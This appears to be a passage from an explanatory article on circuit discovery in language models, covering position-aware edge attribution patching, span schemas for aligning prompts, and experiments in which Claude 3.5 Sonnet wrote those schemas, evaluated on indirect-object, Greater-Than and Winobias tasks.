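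The search can add an edge only once the node that edge leads into is in the circuit. An edge with a score of 9 may therefore be added after one with a score of 1, if the weaker edge provides the only route to it. As a result, a small circuit can omit some of the strongest edges in the graph. Because the search uses absolute scores, it can also add edges that lower the metric, such as those of heads that work against the correct answer.

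Separating positions makes the search much larger. For indirect object prompts that name the indirect object first, the graph has about 593,000 edges on average in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. Computing the scores is still practical for models of that size and above. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used PEAP to study how five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters rate text. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges in a run on the corrupted prompt recovered nearly all of the difference in rating between the two prompts.

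Scoring edges separately at each position does not stop scores from cancelling across examples. Feldhus and colleagues faced this problem because the base prompt deserved the higher rating in half of their prompt pairs and the source prompt did in the other half. An edge that consistently carries the judgment would get positive scores in one half and negative scores in the other, so they corrected the signs before combining the scores. Kramár and colleagues avoid the same problem by taking absolute values before averaging over pairs.

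### A test on prompts that already match

Haklay and colleagues first compared PEAP with position-agnostic EAP on Greater-Than. The prompts in this task are fully aligned, so they could average each edge's scores over examples without further matching. They used GPT-2 small, found the circuits on 500 prompts and evaluated them on another 500, keeping only prompts that the model answered validly.

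They used two measures of faithfulness. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on the task metric divided by the full model's, with no baseline subtracted:

$$F_S(C) = \frac{M(C)}{M(G)}$$

where C is the circuit and G the full model. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same most likely next token. Haklay and colleagues consider the hard measure closer to the model's actual behaviour.

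PEAP's circuits reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of that reduction is expected, because a position-agnostic circuit has to include an edge at all twelve positions even if it matters at only one. Still, the result shows that most of those copies are unnecessary for this task, and that PEAP's estimates are good enough to find the necessary ones.

### Why the scores do not average over other prompts

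PEAP solves neither matching problem. It subtracts the base activation from the source activation at the same position, so the two prompts in a pair must line up. Feldhus and colleagues therefore gave both prompts in each pair the same number of tokens.

Averaging over a dataset is harder because each edge is now identified partly by its token positions. In the earlier 15-token sentence beginning "Then,", an attention edge from S1 to S2 runs from position 3 to position 11. In the 17-token sentence beginning "After the lunch,", it runs from position 5 to position 13. If this edge scores 6 in both sentences and the others score 0, averaging by index gives two edges that score 3 each. An effect that is the same in every sentence then looks like several weaker ones, and adding templates makes each look weaker still. The greedy search also has no common starting point, because the final token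 is at position 15 in one prompt and 17 in the other.

Shifting one sentence by two positions would align this pair, because all the extra words are at the beginning. It would not help with "Then, John and Mary had a long argument, and afterwards John said to". That sentence also has 15 tokens and S1 at position 3, but its S2 is at position 13.

Summing over positions would make the scores comparable again, but it would also cause cancellation and overestimation. Feldhus and colleagues discard positions when they compare circuits from different tasks, so they can count shared edges but can't check whether those edges act at corresponding tokens. Assigning roles by hand would locate edges at only a few tokens, so Haklay and colleagues use schemas, which cover the whole prompt.

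## Schemas that group tokens into labelled spans

A schema divides every prompt in a dataset into the same ordered list of labelled spans, each a run of consecutive tokens. Researchers can then match prompts by span instead of by token, so the subject of one sentence corresponds to the subject of another even if one subject is a single token and the other is five. Haklay and colleagues introduced schemas to average position-by-position edge scores over prompts of different lengths.

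For indirect object identification, they extended the five roles of Wang and colleagues to cover the whole sentence. The table applies their schema for prompts that name the subject first to the 15-token and 17-token sentences used earlier. (IO+1 here means the token after the indirect object.)

| Span | 15-token sentence | 17-token sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Then , | After the lunch , |
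| S1 | John | Alice |
| S1+1 | and | and |
| IO | Mary | Tom |
| IO+1 | went | went |
| Action 1 | to the store . | to the store . |
| S2 | John | Alice |
| Action 2 | gave a drink | gave a drink |
| Final token | to | to |

Both sentences have nine spans, and S2 is the seventh in each, although its token index is 11 in one and 13 in the other. The schema also fits "Then, John and Mary had a long argument, and afterwards John said to", where Action 1 is "a long argument, and afterwards" and Action 2 is "said".

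A schema assumes that its spans come in the same order in every prompt and that each token belongs to exactly one of them. It also assumes that the tokens in a span act as a unit, because the circuit includes or excludes them together.

### One position per span

A schema with k spans defines an abstract computation graph with the same nodes and edges that the model would have on a prompt of k tokens, with one position for each span. The two sentences in the table therefore share one abstract graph. An attention head in this graph can carry information from a span to itself or to any later span, so it connects 45 pairs of spans. In the model's real graph, the same head connects 120 pairs of tokens for the shorter sentence and 153 for the longer one.

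Each abstract edge stands for a set of real edges. Write $G_x$ for the real graph of prompt x, and let e be the abstract edge from component u at span $s_1$ to component v at span $s_2$. On prompt x, this edge corresponds to

$$f_x(e) = \{(u_i, v_j) \in G_x : i \in s_1,\ j \in s_2\}$$

where i and j are token positions. The size of the set depends on the kind of edge:

- An edge that stays at one position, such as one between two MLPs, corresponds to n token-level edges in a span of n tokens.
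- An attention edge from a span of m tokens to a later span of n tokens corresponds to mn edges.
- An attention edge from a span of n tokens to itself corresponds to n(n + 1)/2 edges, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

The score of an abstract edge is the sum of its token-level scores, averaged over the prompts in the dataset D:

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

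Here $g_x(e')$ is PEAP's score for a single token-level edge. The greedy search described earlier then builds a circuit $C_S$ in the abstract graph. Since the last span in this schema contains only the final token, the search starts from the same place for every prompt.

To test the circuit, Haklay and colleagues expand it into a token-level circuit for each prompt:

$$C_x = \bigcup_{e \in C_S} f_x(e)$$

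They ablate every edge of $G_x$ outside $C_x$ and compare the output with the full model's. The same abstract circuit expands to more edges on a prompt with longer spans, so they report the average circuit size over all prompts.

### Scoring "war" and "Black Plague"

Haklay and colleagues illustrate the idea with "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", where "war" could be a span called Subject. In another prompt, the Subject could be "Black Plague". Assuming each of these words is one token, we can assign invented scores to three edges between MLPs at the Subject span.

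| Edge | "war" | "Black" | "Plague" | Sum for "Black Plague" | Average over the two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | −7 | −2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

For edge X, the span sums are 6 and 4, so the abstract edge's score is their average, 5. Averaging by token index would instead give 3.5 at position 2, and at position 3 it would mix the score for "Plague" with the score for "lasted". If the search selects X, the circuit gains one edge on the first prompt and two on the second, for an average of 1.5. One of those two is the edge at "Black", which contributes little.

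**Cancellation inside a span.** Edge Y has the largest single effect in the table, −7 at "Plague", but the lowest average, because the effect at "Black" has the opposite sign. The same problem, on a larger scale, led Haklay and colleagues to separate positions. The sum still sensibly predicts what happens if both edges change together, and the search cannot keep one without the other, but the sum does not show that the two tokens have opposite effects. Effects with opposite signs can also cancel between prompts, because the formula averages signed scores and the search takes absolute values only afterwards.

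Splitting a prompt into spans can never make cancellation worse than summing over the whole prompt. For any one edge, with $g_i$ its score at token i,

$$\left|\sum_i g_i\right| \;\le\; \sum_{s} \left|\sum_{i \in s} g_i\right| \;\le\; \sum_i |g_i|$$

The left side is what remains after summing over all positions, the middle is what remains after summing within spans, and the right side is the total before any cancellation. For the repeated-sequence task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, grouping positions into spans therefore loses at most the 7–13% lost by summing over all positions. Haklay and colleagues do not report how much their schemas lose.

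Summing effects over a span gives longer spans more weight in the average. Edge Z has an effect of 2 at every token, but its span sum is 4 for "Black Plague" and only 2 for "war". With a six-token subject in place of "Black Plague", the span sum would be 12 and the average 7, which would put Z above X.

Span length affects attention edges more because the number of terms is the product of the two spans' lengths. In the indirect-object template with "had a lot of fun at the store", Action 1 has eight tokens. An attention edge from there to the three tokens of "gave a drink" has 24 terms, compared with 12 when Action 1 is "to the store." If each term scores 0.25, the longer version totals 6 and outranks an edge from S1 to S2 that scores 5 on its single pair of tokens. Selecting the longer version also adds 24 token-level edges to the circuit, whereas the edge from S1 to S2 would add one. The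 search ranks edges by score alone, without dividing by the number of token-level edges each one adds.

Another way to combine the scores is to take their absolute values before summing over the tokens of a span. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) does this when scoring attention heads. It studies prompts that give Gemma-2 2B several solved examples, such as countries with their capitals, and then a new country to complete. It treats each country or capital as one position because the names vary in token length. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, and would raise Y's average in the table above from 2 to 9. Longer spans still have an advantage, which may even increase because small errors of either sign now add up.

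Dividing each sum by its number of terms would remove that advantage but would penalise an effect concentrated on one token. If one of four tokens had an effect of 8 and the others had none, the average would be 2. The average would also no longer estimate the effect of patching the whole abstract edge.

### Two orders of names

The order requirement exists because attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the indirect object (IO, "Mary") comes before the first mention of the subject (S1, "John"), so information can pass only from IO to S1. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it can pass only from S1 to IO. The two prompts therefore have different abstract graphs, even though they contain the same roles.

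Researchers call a prompt ABBA if it names the indirect object (A) before the subject (B), and BABA if it names the subject first. The final A is the answer. Wang and colleagues' templates include both orders. Haklay and colleagues could not average scores across the two orders, so they wrote two schemas and treated the prompts as two datasets, each with its own circuit.

They point out that a single schema could cover both orders if it put IO and S1 in the same span, so that "Mary and John" became one span called Names. But this span would mix the signals from the two names, and the task is to tell those names apart. A circuit with an edge from Names to S2 could not show whether S2 receives information from the earlier mention of the subject, from the indirect object, or from both.

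The names can instead be labelled by position, as First name and Second name. Both orders then satisfy the requirement, and the two names stay in separate spans. However, each span now mixes roles across prompts, because First name is the indirect object in ABBA prompts and the subject in BABA prompts. If an edge scores 6 at the subject and 0 at the indirect object, it averages 3 in each span over an equal mixture of the two orders. The order requirement is therefore easy to satisfy, but hard to satisfy with labels that describe what each token does in the task.

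Other work also treats name order as a deeper division than wording. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) calls the order of the names the high-level template and the 15 wordings low-level templates, and balances its dataset across both. Some evidence suggests that the model processes the two orders differently. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) compares an indirect-object sentence with a variant that has a different answer, using interpretable features instead of whole heads. The circuits largely agree with the one Wang and colleagues found, but in one of the two sentences, the heads that copy the answer locate it through a feature for a consecutive entity, one of several subtle differences. Averaging the two orders could obscure such differences even if a schema allowed it.

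The same problem arises in Winobias, a benchmark for gender bias in interpreting pronouns. In "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", "she" refers to the first profession. In "The nurse offered apples to the doctor because she might like them", it refers to the second. Haklay and colleagues label one span as the correct answer and another as the wrong answer, so these two sentences need different schemas. They also separate the prompts by the pronoun's gender and by whether the correct answer fits a stereotype. They end up with eight datasets from 33 pairs of templates.

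Splitting the prompts by span order is manageable when only two spans switch positions. Three spans that can appear in any order have six arrangements, and four have 24. Splitting text that varies this much would leave few prompts for each schema, and each group of prompts would have its own circuit. Haklay and colleagues name the order requirement as a key limitation and suggest that later work might relax it.

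### Covering every token, and empty spans

A researcher who assigns roles by hand chooses a few tokens and ignores the rest, but a schema has to place every token in a span. Otherwise, some token-level edges would have no abstract counterpart, and the evaluation would need a separate rule for whether to keep or ablate them. Covering every token also ensures that one like the comma in the docstring circuit isn't left out. But if the comma shares a span with the argument before it, the circuit cannot show which of the two tokens matters.

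Bakalova and colleagues used their broad coverage to test tokens that seem to be filler. Their prompts have a separator between each country and its capital and another between examples. They ablated all attention edges involving any separator except the last, where the model gives its answer. With ten examples, accuracy on capitals fell only from 0.88 to 0.85. On a copying task with three examples, it fell from 1.00 to 0.88, so even punctuation can have some effect.

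Some prompts have no text for one of the spans. For example, if a schema has a separate span for the gift, "John gave a drink to" has text for it but "John said to" does not. Haklay and colleagues allow such a span to be empty. The averaging formula then gives the missing span a score of 0, because it adds nothing to the sum but the prompt still counts in |D|. If half the prompts have no gift, an edge that scores 6 on the others gets an average of 3. An average over hand-assigned roles that skips prompts without the role would give 6.

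Neither choice is clearly better. Counting the zeros ranks an edge by its effect across the whole dataset, so a mechanism that matters a lot in only a few prompts may be left out of the circuit. Skipping them gives rare spans more influence but bases their averages on fewer examples.

Empty spans can also break a circuit during evaluation. If the abstract circuit carries information from the subject to the gift and then to the final token, this path disappears on a prompt without a gift, because both edges correspond to nothing. The search guarantees that the abstract circuit connects the input to the output, but not that every expansion of it does. Broader labels reduce the problem, as in the nine-span schema, where Action 2 holds "gave a drink" in one prompt and "said" in another.

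### What replaces the ablated activations

A schema solves the problem of averaging over a dataset, but it does not align the tokens within a pair of prompts, and PEAP still requires them to line up. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), attribution methods of this kind usually require a source prompt that changes only the feature under study and keeps the surface form, length and tokenisation. Otherwise the difference also reflects incidental changes in the words.

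Haklay and colleagues meet this requirement for indirect objects by giving each source prompt three unrelated names and the same structure as its base prompt, so the two have equal length. Bakalova and colleagues apply a similar rule to each span, replacing "Moldova" or "Chisinau" with a random word that has the same number of tokens. Their position-level circuits treat a name as one unit, but the patches still match token by token.

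The procedure for Winobias is less clear. Haklay and colleagues avoid paired source prompts there because each choice of pair would isolate only part of the mechanism for interpreting pronouns. Instead, they use average activations from 16 examples, drawn from all four combinations of pronoun and stereotype, both to find the circuit and to test it. All their professions are single tokens, so variants of one template can have equal lengths, but different templates may differ in length. They do not say whether the 16 examples share the base prompt's template, or give a rule for assigning averages to tokens when lengths differ.

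If the examples share a template, averaging by token index works as it did for Wang and colleagues. If not, one alternative is to average over all the tokens in a span and write the result to each token of the corresponding span. Every token in "had too many of them" would then receive the same vector, a state the model is unlikely to produce on normal text. A third possibility is to interpolate between the ends of the span.

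The choice between averaging over one template and averaging over several could change the measured faithfulness, and perhaps the circuit itself. Miller and colleagues argue that the type of ablation determines which task a circuit has to perform, and therefore which circuit is best. Averaging over several templates would remove some of the sentence structure that a single-template average keeps, so the circuit would have to reconstruct it.

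Recent work on the indirect-object circuit still relies on templates at this step. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) switches each head on or off separately at each position and replaces the output of any head that is off with its average over prompts from the matching template. With a schema, a researcher could average scores over newspaper sentences that have the same spans in the same order. Each sentence would still need a source prompt of equal length or some other rule for ablation.

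### How wide to make a span

At one extreme, every token has its own span, and the abstract graph is the model's real graph. The Greater-Than schema works this way, with twelve spans for twelve tokens. At the other extreme, one span covers the whole prompt, and each edge is either in the circuit at every position or absent, as in a position-agnostic circuit. Narrower spans show more precisely where a computation happens, but they only fit prompts that are more alike.

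Some tokens can share a span without affecting any scores. In a model that reads from left to right, the base and source runs are identical until the first token that differs, so edges among the earlier tokens score exactly 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* confirms this on its own prompts, where all 17 positions before the first difference scored 0 in all 75 runs. The invented scores for "war" and "Black Plague" therefore need source prompts that change the subject. The usual Greater-Than source prompts change only the last two digits of the start year, so an edge between MLPs at the subject would always score 0.

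Grouping an unimportant token with an important one makes the circuit larger. If the two tokens of a start year, "17" and "41", are in one span, adding an edge that matters only at "41" also adds a useless copy at "17". Haklay and colleagues compared a schema that split the year with one that kept it whole. The whole-year schema gave less faithful circuits at small sizes, as the extra copies would suggest, but more faithful ones at large sizes, which the copies do not obviously explain.

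Wide spans can also hide a mechanism entirely. An earlier study had merged all the countries in the prompt into one node and all the capitals into another, but Bakalova and colleagues gave each country and each capital its own position. They first tested a circuit in which each capital receives information only from its own country, and the final separator receives information from the capitals and the new country. With ten examples, this circuit reached an accuracy of 0.41, compared with 0.88 for the full model. Adding edges from each country to the next and from each capital to the next raised accuracy to 0.80. A graph with all the countries in one span would not show the edges between countries, because they would lie inside the span.

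The treatment of edges inside spans also affects faithfulness. Bakalova and colleagues never ablate these edges at positions that belong to the circuit. This exempts little of the model from ablation when a span is one country's name, but much wider spans would exempt more. A single span covering the whole prompt would give perfect faithfulness without explaining anything. Haklay and colleagues include these edges in the circuit only if they are selected, like any other edge, though selecting an attention edge from a span to itself adds every pair of tokens inside it.

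Bakalova and colleagues' approach is more general than a fixed schema in one way. The rule "each country to the next" applies to a prompt with three examples or ten, while a schema with k spans has no place for an additional example. They chose their circuits on the 2-billion-parameter model and applied them unchanged to the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions. With ten examples, the circuits kept at least 90% of the full model's accuracy at all three sizes.

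Sometimes a wide span is the only option. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how models answer the same question about a text and about an image. They divided each prompt into the data, the question and the final token. The question's tokens match because its wording is the same in both versions, but a word in a list has no single counterpart among the patches of an image. For the data, they therefore compared only which components were in the circuits, regardless of position, and found almost no overlap. Ignoring position makes a match easier to find, so the wide span probably did not cause that result. But they could not have determined where in the data a shared component acted.

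Haklay and colleagues say that there is no single gold standard for schemas and that researchers cannot tell in advance which kinds will give small, faithful circuits. The best way to divide a prompt into spans depends partly on the model. Their indirect-object schema builds on roles that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small, and another model may use different tokens. The tokeniser matters too, as Llama-3-8B's splitting of years showed. Researchers also cannot check a schema against the true circuit, because which circuit counts as best depends on the ablation.

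Researchers can check whether a span may be too wide by looking at the scores PEAP computes for each token before the schema combines them. If the effects within a span have opposite signs or come mostly from one token, splitting the span may give a smaller or clearer circuit. Haklay and colleagues compare whole schemas by how faithful their circuits are at each circuit size, which also lets them test schemas that a language model has written.

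## Schemas written by language models, and the circuits they yield

Writing a schema by hand requires knowledge of the task and of the model under study, and someone must then divide every prompt into spans. Haklay and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, for both steps. Its schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those from human schemas, although a third of the runs failed a basic check on the labelling. The experiments did not test whether the circuits contain the right components.

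Claude, the labelling model, divides the text. The researchers want to find a circuit in the studied model, which is either GPT-2 small or Llama-3-8B.

### From fifteen prompts to one schema

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw three groups of five prompts from the dataset, and ask the labelling model to write a schema for each group.
2. Show it all 15 prompts and the three drafts, and ask for one merged schema.
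3. Ask it to apply the merged schema to each of the 15 prompts. After an invalid answer, explain the error and ask again. Move on after three failures.
4. Keep the schema if it fits at least 80% of these prompts, or 12 of the 15. Otherwise, describe the problems and start again.
5. Apply the accepted schema to every prompt in the full dataset, one at a time. The run succeeds if at least 90% of the answers are valid.

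An answer is valid if it has all the spans in the right order, adds no others, and puts each token in exactly one span of consecutive tokens. A program can check all of this. It accepts empty spans only after several attempts, so that Claude does not leave a span empty without good reason. The instructions also require the last token to have its own span. They include no sample schemas, because samples might influence how Claude divides the text.

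One of Claude's schemas for indirect object identification has ten spans. The table shows how it would divide two of the prompts.

| Span | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Time Marker | Then , | Then , |
| First Person | Michael | Jessica |
| Conjunction | and | and |
| Second Person | Matthew | Elizabeth |
| Main Event | had a long argument | went to the office |
| Punctuation | , | . |
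| Time Transition | and afterwards | (empty) |
| Active Person | Michael | Jessica |
| Secondary Action | said | gave a drink |
| Final Preposition | to | to |

In these prompts, which name the subject first, First Person is S1, Second Person is the indirect object and Active Person is S2. The schema therefore distinguishes the same roles that Wang and colleagues chose by hand, but uses different names for them.

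### Which tokens the studied model relies on

A schema can make sense to a reader and still suit the studied model badly. In another example from Haklay and colleagues, a span called Primary Subjects holds "Jason and Crystal" in the prompt "While Jason and Crystal were commuting to the hospital, Jason gave a kiss to". This grouping is reasonable, but it merges S1, the token after S1 and the indirect object, much like the Names span discussed earlier.

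Claude has only the text to go on, and the text does not show which tokens matter to GPT-2 small. In a second version of the procedure, the researchers therefore attach a mask to each prompt that marks the influential tokens. They first compute a saliency score for the token at position t:

$$s(t) = \lVert e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} M(x) \rVert$$

Here $e_t$ is the token's embedding and M is the task metric, such as the logit difference. The score is high if the metric is sensitive to the embedding. The mask is then

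$$m(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{\exp(s(t))}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(s(i))} > \dfrac{1}{n} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

for a prompt of n tokens. The fraction turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the mask marks every token with more than an equal share. Suppose a four-token prompt has scores of 2, 2, 0 and 0. The shares are about 0.44, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.06, so the mask marks the first two tokens. If the first score were 5 instead, its share would be 0.94 and the second token's would fall to 0.05. The mask would then leave out the second token, although its own score had not changed.

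Because masks vary from prompt to prompt, the instructions tell Claude to give a token its own span only if the masks mark it in many examples. In one set of five prompts for indirect object identification, the masks mark the indirect object and both mentions of the subject in all five. They mark the "and" between the names in two of the five, and "afterwards" in three of the four that contain it. The ten-span schema has a span for each of these.

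None of the five masks marks the final "to", even though the model makes its prediction there. The score measures sensitivity to the token's own embedding, but attention heads can move important information to a position whose original token matters little. The rule that the last token gets its own span handles this case. No such rule covers other positions that collect information, like the comma in the docstring circuit, so a mask could miss them.

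Haklay and colleagues tried two other ways of finding influential tokens. One patches each token's embedding in turn, and the other adds up the estimated effects of all components at each position. Both led to similar schemas, but both methods require replacement activations from other text, so the researchers kept the gradient score.

### Validity and correctness

Validity measures only whether an answer has the right form. To check whether the labels also make sense, a person applied each of Claude's schemas by hand to every template. Correctness is the share of spans on which Claude and the person agree, averaged over prompts. In the table, Winobias-I contains the prompts in which the correct profession comes first, and Winobias-II contains those in which it comes second.

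| Studied model and dataset | No mask: valid | Correct | Validity over three runs | Mask: valid | Correct | Validity over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, ABBA | 92.4% | 88.3% | 48.1–92.4% | 98.7% | 86.8% | 65.2–98.7% |
| GPT-2 small, BABA | 98.0% | 91.7% | 55.1–98.0% | 93.7% | 88.5% | 87.5–98.4% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 100% | 100% | 98.8–100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
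| Llama-3-8B, ABBA | 99.9% | 96.0% | 96.7–99.9% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 88.1–95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, BABA | 95.1% | 81.5% | 62.6–96.1% | 98.2% | 92.3% | 95.4–98.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias-I | 98.5% | 89.0% | 77.6–98.5% | 96.5% | 98.6% | 71.4–96.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias-II | 99.9% | 97.9% | 76.6–99.9% | 98.2% | 95.4% | 58.7–98.2% |

The "valid" columns are more favourable than a typical run, because Haklay and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times for each row and method and used the run with the highest validity. Of the 42 runs, 14 fell below the 90% threshold, and the worst reached only 48.1%. Three attempts were enough to get at least one successful run for every row and method, but a researcher who made only one attempt would often have to repeat it.

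(The published tables do not quite agree. One caption identifies the first run as the one in the main results, while most of the figures match the best run. The 96.1% for Llama-3-8B on ABBA prompts lies outside its own range, probably because the tables list 95.1% and 96.1% in opposite places.)

Much of the variation seems to come from chance differences in the schemas Claude writes. Without a mask, Claude gets nearly the same ABBA prompts whether the studied model is GPT-2 small or Llama-3-8B. Yet the three runs for each model gave validities of 48.1%, 92.4% and 88.8% for GPT-2 small and 99.9%, 96.7% and 99.8% for Llama-3-8B. The mask doesn't clearly improve validity; in the reported figures, it raises validity for two datasets and lowers it for four.

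Correctness is harder to interpret because it counts all spans equally. A single token on the wrong side of a boundary makes two spans wrong. For a ten-span schema, 86.8% would mean about 1.3 wrong spans per prompt, which might be harmless if the misplaced token is a comma but serious if it is part of a name. Correctness also measures only whether the spans fit the schema, not whether the schema is good.

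The researchers removed prompts with invalid labels from both discovery and evaluation. They kept prompts whose labels were valid but incorrect, since no program could find these in general. To compare circuits fairly, they evaluated every circuit on the prompts that all runs had labelled validly, about 90% of the total. The results therefore exclude the prompts that are hardest to divide.

Haklay and colleagues tried three models for labelling prompts, and two of them, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, failed to meet the validity thresholds. All three date from 2024, so current models may label prompts more reliably.

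### Faithfulness at each circuit size

For each task, the researchers compared position-agnostic circuits with circuits from a human schema, Claude's schema, and Claude's schema with the mask. They used 500 prompts to find the circuits and another 500 to evaluate them. They again measured soft faithfulness (the circuit's score divided by the full model's) and hard faithfulness (the share of prompts for which the circuit and the full model have the same most likely next token).

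The indirect object identification experiments use only prompts that the studied model answers correctly. GPT-2 small answered 92.5% of ABBA prompts and 87.1% of BABA prompts correctly, and Llama-3-8B answered 71.7% and 73.4%. The main results use ABBA prompts. The Greater-Than experiments use only GPT-2 small because of how Llama-3-8B splits years into tokens, and the Winobias experiments use only Llama-3-8B.

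The paper plots faithfulness against the number of edges, on a logarithmic scale. The marked sizes run from 32 to about 131,000 edges for GPT-2 small and from about 2,000 to 8.4 million for Llama-3-8B. There is no table of values, so only broad comparisons are possible.

The clearest finding is that circuits from all the schemas reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than position-agnostic circuits. As with Greater-Than, part of this size difference comes from the comparison itself, because a position-agnostic circuit must include each of its edges at every position.

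Differences among the schemas were smaller and varied by task.

On the Greater-Than task, the human schema and Claude's schema with the mask both split the start year into two spans, one for each pair of digits, and their circuits did not differ significantly in faithfulness. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits in one span. This was the whole-year schema discussed earlier, which did worse only at small circuit sizes. The task is a weak test of automatic labelling because every prompt has the same twelve token positions, so each position could have its own span.

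On the indirect-object task, the automatic schemas came close to the human one in GPT-2 small and did slightly better in Llama-3-8B in the main results. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the human schema fits Llama-3-8B less well because its roles come from work on GPT-2 small. That is plausible, but across all three runs they found no significant difference among the three kinds of schema in Llama-3-8B, so the automatic schemas may have no real advantage there.

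On Winobias, Claude's schema was better with the mask than without it, and its faithfulness came close to that of the 13-span human schema. Over all the runs, however, circuits found with the human schema were generally best at reproducing the model's most likely token. Their curves were shaped like the others but rose at smaller circuit sizes, which suggests that the search found important components sooner.

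The main text describes the mask as a significant boost, but the additional runs make this less certain. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the gap between the schemas shrank in one of the three runs on ABBA prompts and was small in two of the three on BABA prompts. The schemas generally performed alike on soft faithfulness. The evidence for separating positions is therefore much stronger than for any particular way of writing the schema.

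A useful control would have been a schema with arbitrary boundaries, such as spans of equal length. Without one, the results do not show how much of the improvement depends on meaningful labels and how much would come from any division of the prompt. The prompts also came from templates, so the procedure has not been tested on text written without them.

### Small Winobias circuits and the correct answer

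Each Winobias prompt ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "The pronoun she refers to the", which the model should complete with a profession. In the earlier example about a doctor with too many apples, the correct answer is "doctor", which goes against a gender stereotype. On prompts like this, Llama-3-8B gave the correct profession only 34.5% of the time and the stereotyped one 64.8% of the time. When the professions were swapped so that the correct answer fitted the stereotype, it was right 81.6% of the time. Haklay and colleagues wanted to find the components behind the biased answers, so they searched for circuits using only prompts on which the model gave the stereotyped profession.

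The soft faithfulness curves first fell sharply and then rose. The metric is the logit of the correct profession minus the logit of the wrong one. On these prompts the full model gives the wrong profession the higher logit, so its score is negative. If that score is −2, a circuit that also scores −2 has a soft faithfulness of 1, and a circuit that scores +1, giving the correct profession the higher logit, has a soft faithfulness of −0.5. A drop in the curve therefore means that the circuit's output is shifting towards the correct answer while the full model gives the wrong one.

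The circuits' most likely tokens confirm this. Near the bottom of the drop, the circuits often produced the correct profession. As they grew, they produced the biased answer more often and soft faithfulness rose. This pattern appeared with every schema and in every run, and was stronger when the circuits separated token positions.

Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components influence both answers, but did not examine individual components. The search may also contribute. It ranks edges by absolute score, so it can add strong edges that favour the correct profession before the edges that outweigh them. In either case, these small circuits explain the bias poorly, even though the researchers found them using only biased answers.

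Other circuits have a similar weakness. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* measured how often circuits give the same answer as the full model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. It tested the hand-built circuit of Wang and colleagues and three automatically found circuits on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. With ablated activations replaced by averages, the circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The hand-built circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the errors, even though it scored 0.956 on a normalised measure of faithfulness.

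None of those circuits came from PEAP, but the finding limits what the schema results on indirect objects can show. Haklay and colleagues left out the prompts that the model answered wrongly, so a circuit could reach a hard faithfulness of 1 on the remaining prompts by always giving the correct name, without reproducing how the model fails.

Using more errors in the search helps only partly. When *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* gave errors half the weight in an ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. A more targeted repair, which added 63 pairs of a head and a token role to the hand-built circuit, worked better. On new prompts, it raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

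### Faithful circuits and known components

Haklay and colleagues say that separating positions can improve both precision and recall, meaning that a circuit includes fewer irrelevant edges and misses fewer important ones. In their experiments, they instead compare the faithfulness of circuits of the same size. They do not compare the heads in these circuits with those in the circuits that other researchers built by hand.

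Indirect object identification would be a natural task for this comparison. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), a study of how patched components interact, calls the hand-built circuit the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model, partly because it is specified down to token positions. Each head-role pair in the circuit corresponds to a node in the human schema's abstract graph. Claude's ten-span schema would also allow the comparison because it separates the same roles. The schema with a Primary Subjects span would not, because a head at S1 and a head at the indirect object would map to the same node.

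The comparison would also depend on the source prompts. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a common ranking by patching effect would leave four known induction heads out of the top 26 when the source prompts swap tokens symmetrically. These heads help detect the repeated name. With source prompts that contain three different names, one of the four ranks second. Haklay and colleagues used three unrelated names, so their search had a chance to find these heads.

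This is worth checking because searches based on scores can miss known components. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) found that when EAP alone kept only a small share of the edges, it failed to recover all the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. These heads work together, and each scores low individually. Using EAP to make a generous first selection and then applying a separate pruning method kept all four. PEAP scores edges in much the same way, but it scores each position separately, which might reveal heads that act mainly at END.

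*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes this kind of comparison. It runs six algorithms on GPT-2 small and measures how much their top-scoring heads overlap with the hand-built circuit, to check that the algorithms find the right components and not merely a high-scoring subgraph. The six do not include PEAP, and the comparison treats each head as a whole and ignores position.

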